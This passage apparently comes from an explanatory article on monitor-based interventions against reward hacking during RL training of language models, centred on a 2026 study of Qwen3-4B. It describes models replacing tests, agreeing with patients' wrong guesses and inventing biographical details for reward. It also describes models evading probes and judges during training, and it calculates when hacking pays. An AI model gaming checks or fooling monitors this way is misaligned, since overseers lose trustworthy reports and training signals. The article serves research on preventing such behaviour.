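Something similar happened to a language model with 8 billion parameters in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The monitor was designed to catch every case of one kind of cheating and miss all the others. A penalty eliminated the kind it caught, but another kind rose to about 26% of attempts. Before this training, the model had cheated in any way on 4.7% of attempts. The result was similar for every penalty size tested, as expected when h and f are both zero for the kind that the monitor misses. A developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the model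 no longer cheated.

### Three tasks with a flaw

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report the most detailed test of imperfect monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. Each task had a flaw that allowed reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the flaw instead of doing what the designer intended.

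| Task | Reward | How the model can hack it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the tests with its own |
| Medical questions | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong guess | Agree with the patient |
| Short biographies | Scores for detail, correctness and quality, with detail counting double | Add many false details |

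Each set-up had ten runs, each with a different random seed. On the programming task, a run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct solutions or if the model's answers became useless. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacked.

The researchers made artificial monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping the true labels of 10%, 30% or 50% of answers. They also used two kinds of real monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer. The standard penalty for a flagged answer was 3, the same as the reward for passing the tests.

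In most runs with a real monitor, the model still hacked. After training with the standard judge, it solved 12.7% of test problems, barely more than the roughly 12% it had solved before training. With the probe, it solved slightly fewer than it had before training. The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy prevented hacking and improved performance at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Among the artificial monitors, higher accuracy meant less hacking and better performance.

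### When hacking pays

Wong and colleagues compare the average rewards for hacking and for trying to solve the problem. A successful hack or a correct solution earns 3.5, a failed attempt earns 0.5, and a flag subtracts 3. A monitor with 90% accuracy flags nine hacks in ten, so a hack is worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

The model solved about 35% of problems when hacking began to rise sharply, so the expected reward for an honest attempt was 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.55 before penalties. False alarms on 10% of attempts subtract 0.3, which leaves 1.25. The paper describes these false alarms as affecting correct attempts, but flagging only 10% of those would leave about 1.45. The 1.25 figure is correct if the monitor also flags 10% of failed attempts, as it does when the labels flip at random.

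For a monitor with accuracy a, a hack is worth 3.5 − 3a and an honest attempt 1.55 − 3(1 − a). The two are equal at a = 0.825, or about 83%. More generally, honest attempts are worth more when

(h − f)c > 3(1 − s)

where s is the share of problems the model solves. With s = 0.35, the right side is 1.95. The last two rows of this table apply the same calculation to the real monitors, using their error rates on a separate set of answers before training.

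| Monitor | Hacks flagged | False alarms | Value of a hack | Value of an honest attempt | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 4.88 |
| Random errors, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | no penalty is enough |
| Judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 | 3.06 |
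| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 | 4.71 |

By this calculation, the model should have had a stronger incentive to hack under the random monitor with 70% accuracy than under either real monitor. But it hacked no more often in those runs, so error rates alone can't explain the results. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely whatever the model writes. That holds for the artificial monitors but not for the probe or the judge, which a model can learn to evade during training.

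A comparison of two judges also suggests that a judge's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well the model performs afterward. On the same answers, the standard judge was 85.7% accurate and a more capable one, GLM 5.1, was 85.2% accurate. But the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training with the standard judge.

The calculation also treats all problems as equally hard, although group-relative training compares attempts at the same problem. On a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt is worth 0.2 under the 90% accurate monitor, while a hack is worth 0.8. The penalty would have to exceed 3.75 to make the hack worth less. The accuracy required to make hacking worth less than an honest attempt also changes as the model improves. At the model's starting solve rate of 20% on the training problems, the two are worth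 the same at 90% accuracy.

Easier problems should therefore make hacking less attractive, and they did. On a set of problems with a starting solve rate of 49%, the model hacked in six of ten unmonitored runs, and hacking rose sharply about 70 training steps later on average. The calculation doesn't explain why the model never hacked in the other four, since without a monitor a hack is always worth at least as much as an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers counteract the effect of an occasional hack.

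### Larger penalties and looser thresholds

The researchers also tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points, which are 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing the tests. The smallest didn't reduce hacking at all, because even a perfect monitor would need a penalty of 1.95, as the table shows. The larger penalties reduced hacking, and 6 points is more than the table lists for either real monitor.

Larger penalties also carried a risk of collapse, in which the model ends up submitting useless answers. In one set-up, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. At the largest penalty size, 40% of these runs collapsed. In one run the paper examines closely, nearly all the flags were false alarms. A few useless answers went unflagged and scored higher than flagged honest failures, so training made useless answers more common. Collapse was rare overall,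 occurring in 12 of the study's 670 training runs.

Another way to strengthen a penalty is to lower the score at which the monitor flags an answer. These are the probe's error rates on the programming task at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Hacks flagged | False alarms | h − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 |
| Standard | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Loose | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 |

The strict threshold failed to reduce hacking. Catching more hacks generally worked better, and Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false alarms to do so. They had set the loose threshold to give 10% false alarms on the data used to develop the probe, but that rate was a poor guide to the rate on a different kind of text.

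*HACKTRACE* shows how much the choice of monitor can matter at a given penalty weight. In longer training runs with a weight of 1, models trained against its monitor cheated in 0.0% of attempts and passed honestly in 21.3%. Models trained against a different monitor, fitted to the same labels, cheated in 50.9% and passed honestly in 12.5%. At a weight of 0.5, however, the HACKTRACE monitor gave the worse result.

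### Dropping flagged attempts

The training program can leave a flagged attempt out of the update instead of penalising it. The program also excludes the attempt from the group average, so it doesn't affect how the model learns from the others. A false alarm then wastes a good attempt but doesn't teach the model to avoid it. If the monitor flags most of a group, however, the model has few attempts left to learn from.

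The drawback is that dropping an attempt doesn't teach the model that anything was wrong with it. A hack that the monitor misses still earns the full reward of 3.5, while an honest attempt averages 1.55. A more accurate monitor misses fewer hacks, but each one it misses still encourages hacking.

Even with perfect labels, the model still hacked in four of the ten runs. The labels were perfect only under the researchers' narrow definition, which counted an answer as a hack only if the model had replaced the tests and its code was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model learned to replace the tests. Wong and colleagues therefore pair dropping flagged answers with a loose threshold, which also removes many borderline answers. They recommend dropping for probes, but found no benefit with judges.

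A third option is the method from *Gradient Routing* mentioned earlier. Flagged attempts update only a set of added parameters, which the researchers delete after training. This reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers deleted the added parameters but hadn't used the monitor to decide which attempts updated them, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts. However, the method needs a second training task without the flaw.

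### Medical answers and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge, and dropped the answers the probe flagged instead of penalising them. Compared with training without a monitor, the hacking rate changed as follows:

| Task and monitor | Original set-up | Improved set-up |
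|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

On the medical questions, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. The original probe's failure isn't surprising, because it flagged 18% of hacks and 10% of honest answers. At the lower threshold, it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of honest answers.

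Before training, the biography probe flagged 68% of hacks in the test data, with a false-alarm rate of 32%. During training, it flagged only about 30% of hacks. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the probe was no more likely to flag a hack than an honest biography.

The improved judge prevented hacking on the biographies, but the model still learned less than it would have from a task without the flaw.

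| Training | Detail score | Share of claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Without the flaw | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| With the flaw, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| With the flaw, original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| With the flaw, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| With the flaw, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

This difference isn't visible in the study's overall performance score for biographies, which adds detail, correctness and quality with equal weights. The unmonitored model scored 1.46 and the model trained with the improved judge scored 1.25, even though the unmonitored model's biographies were mostly false.
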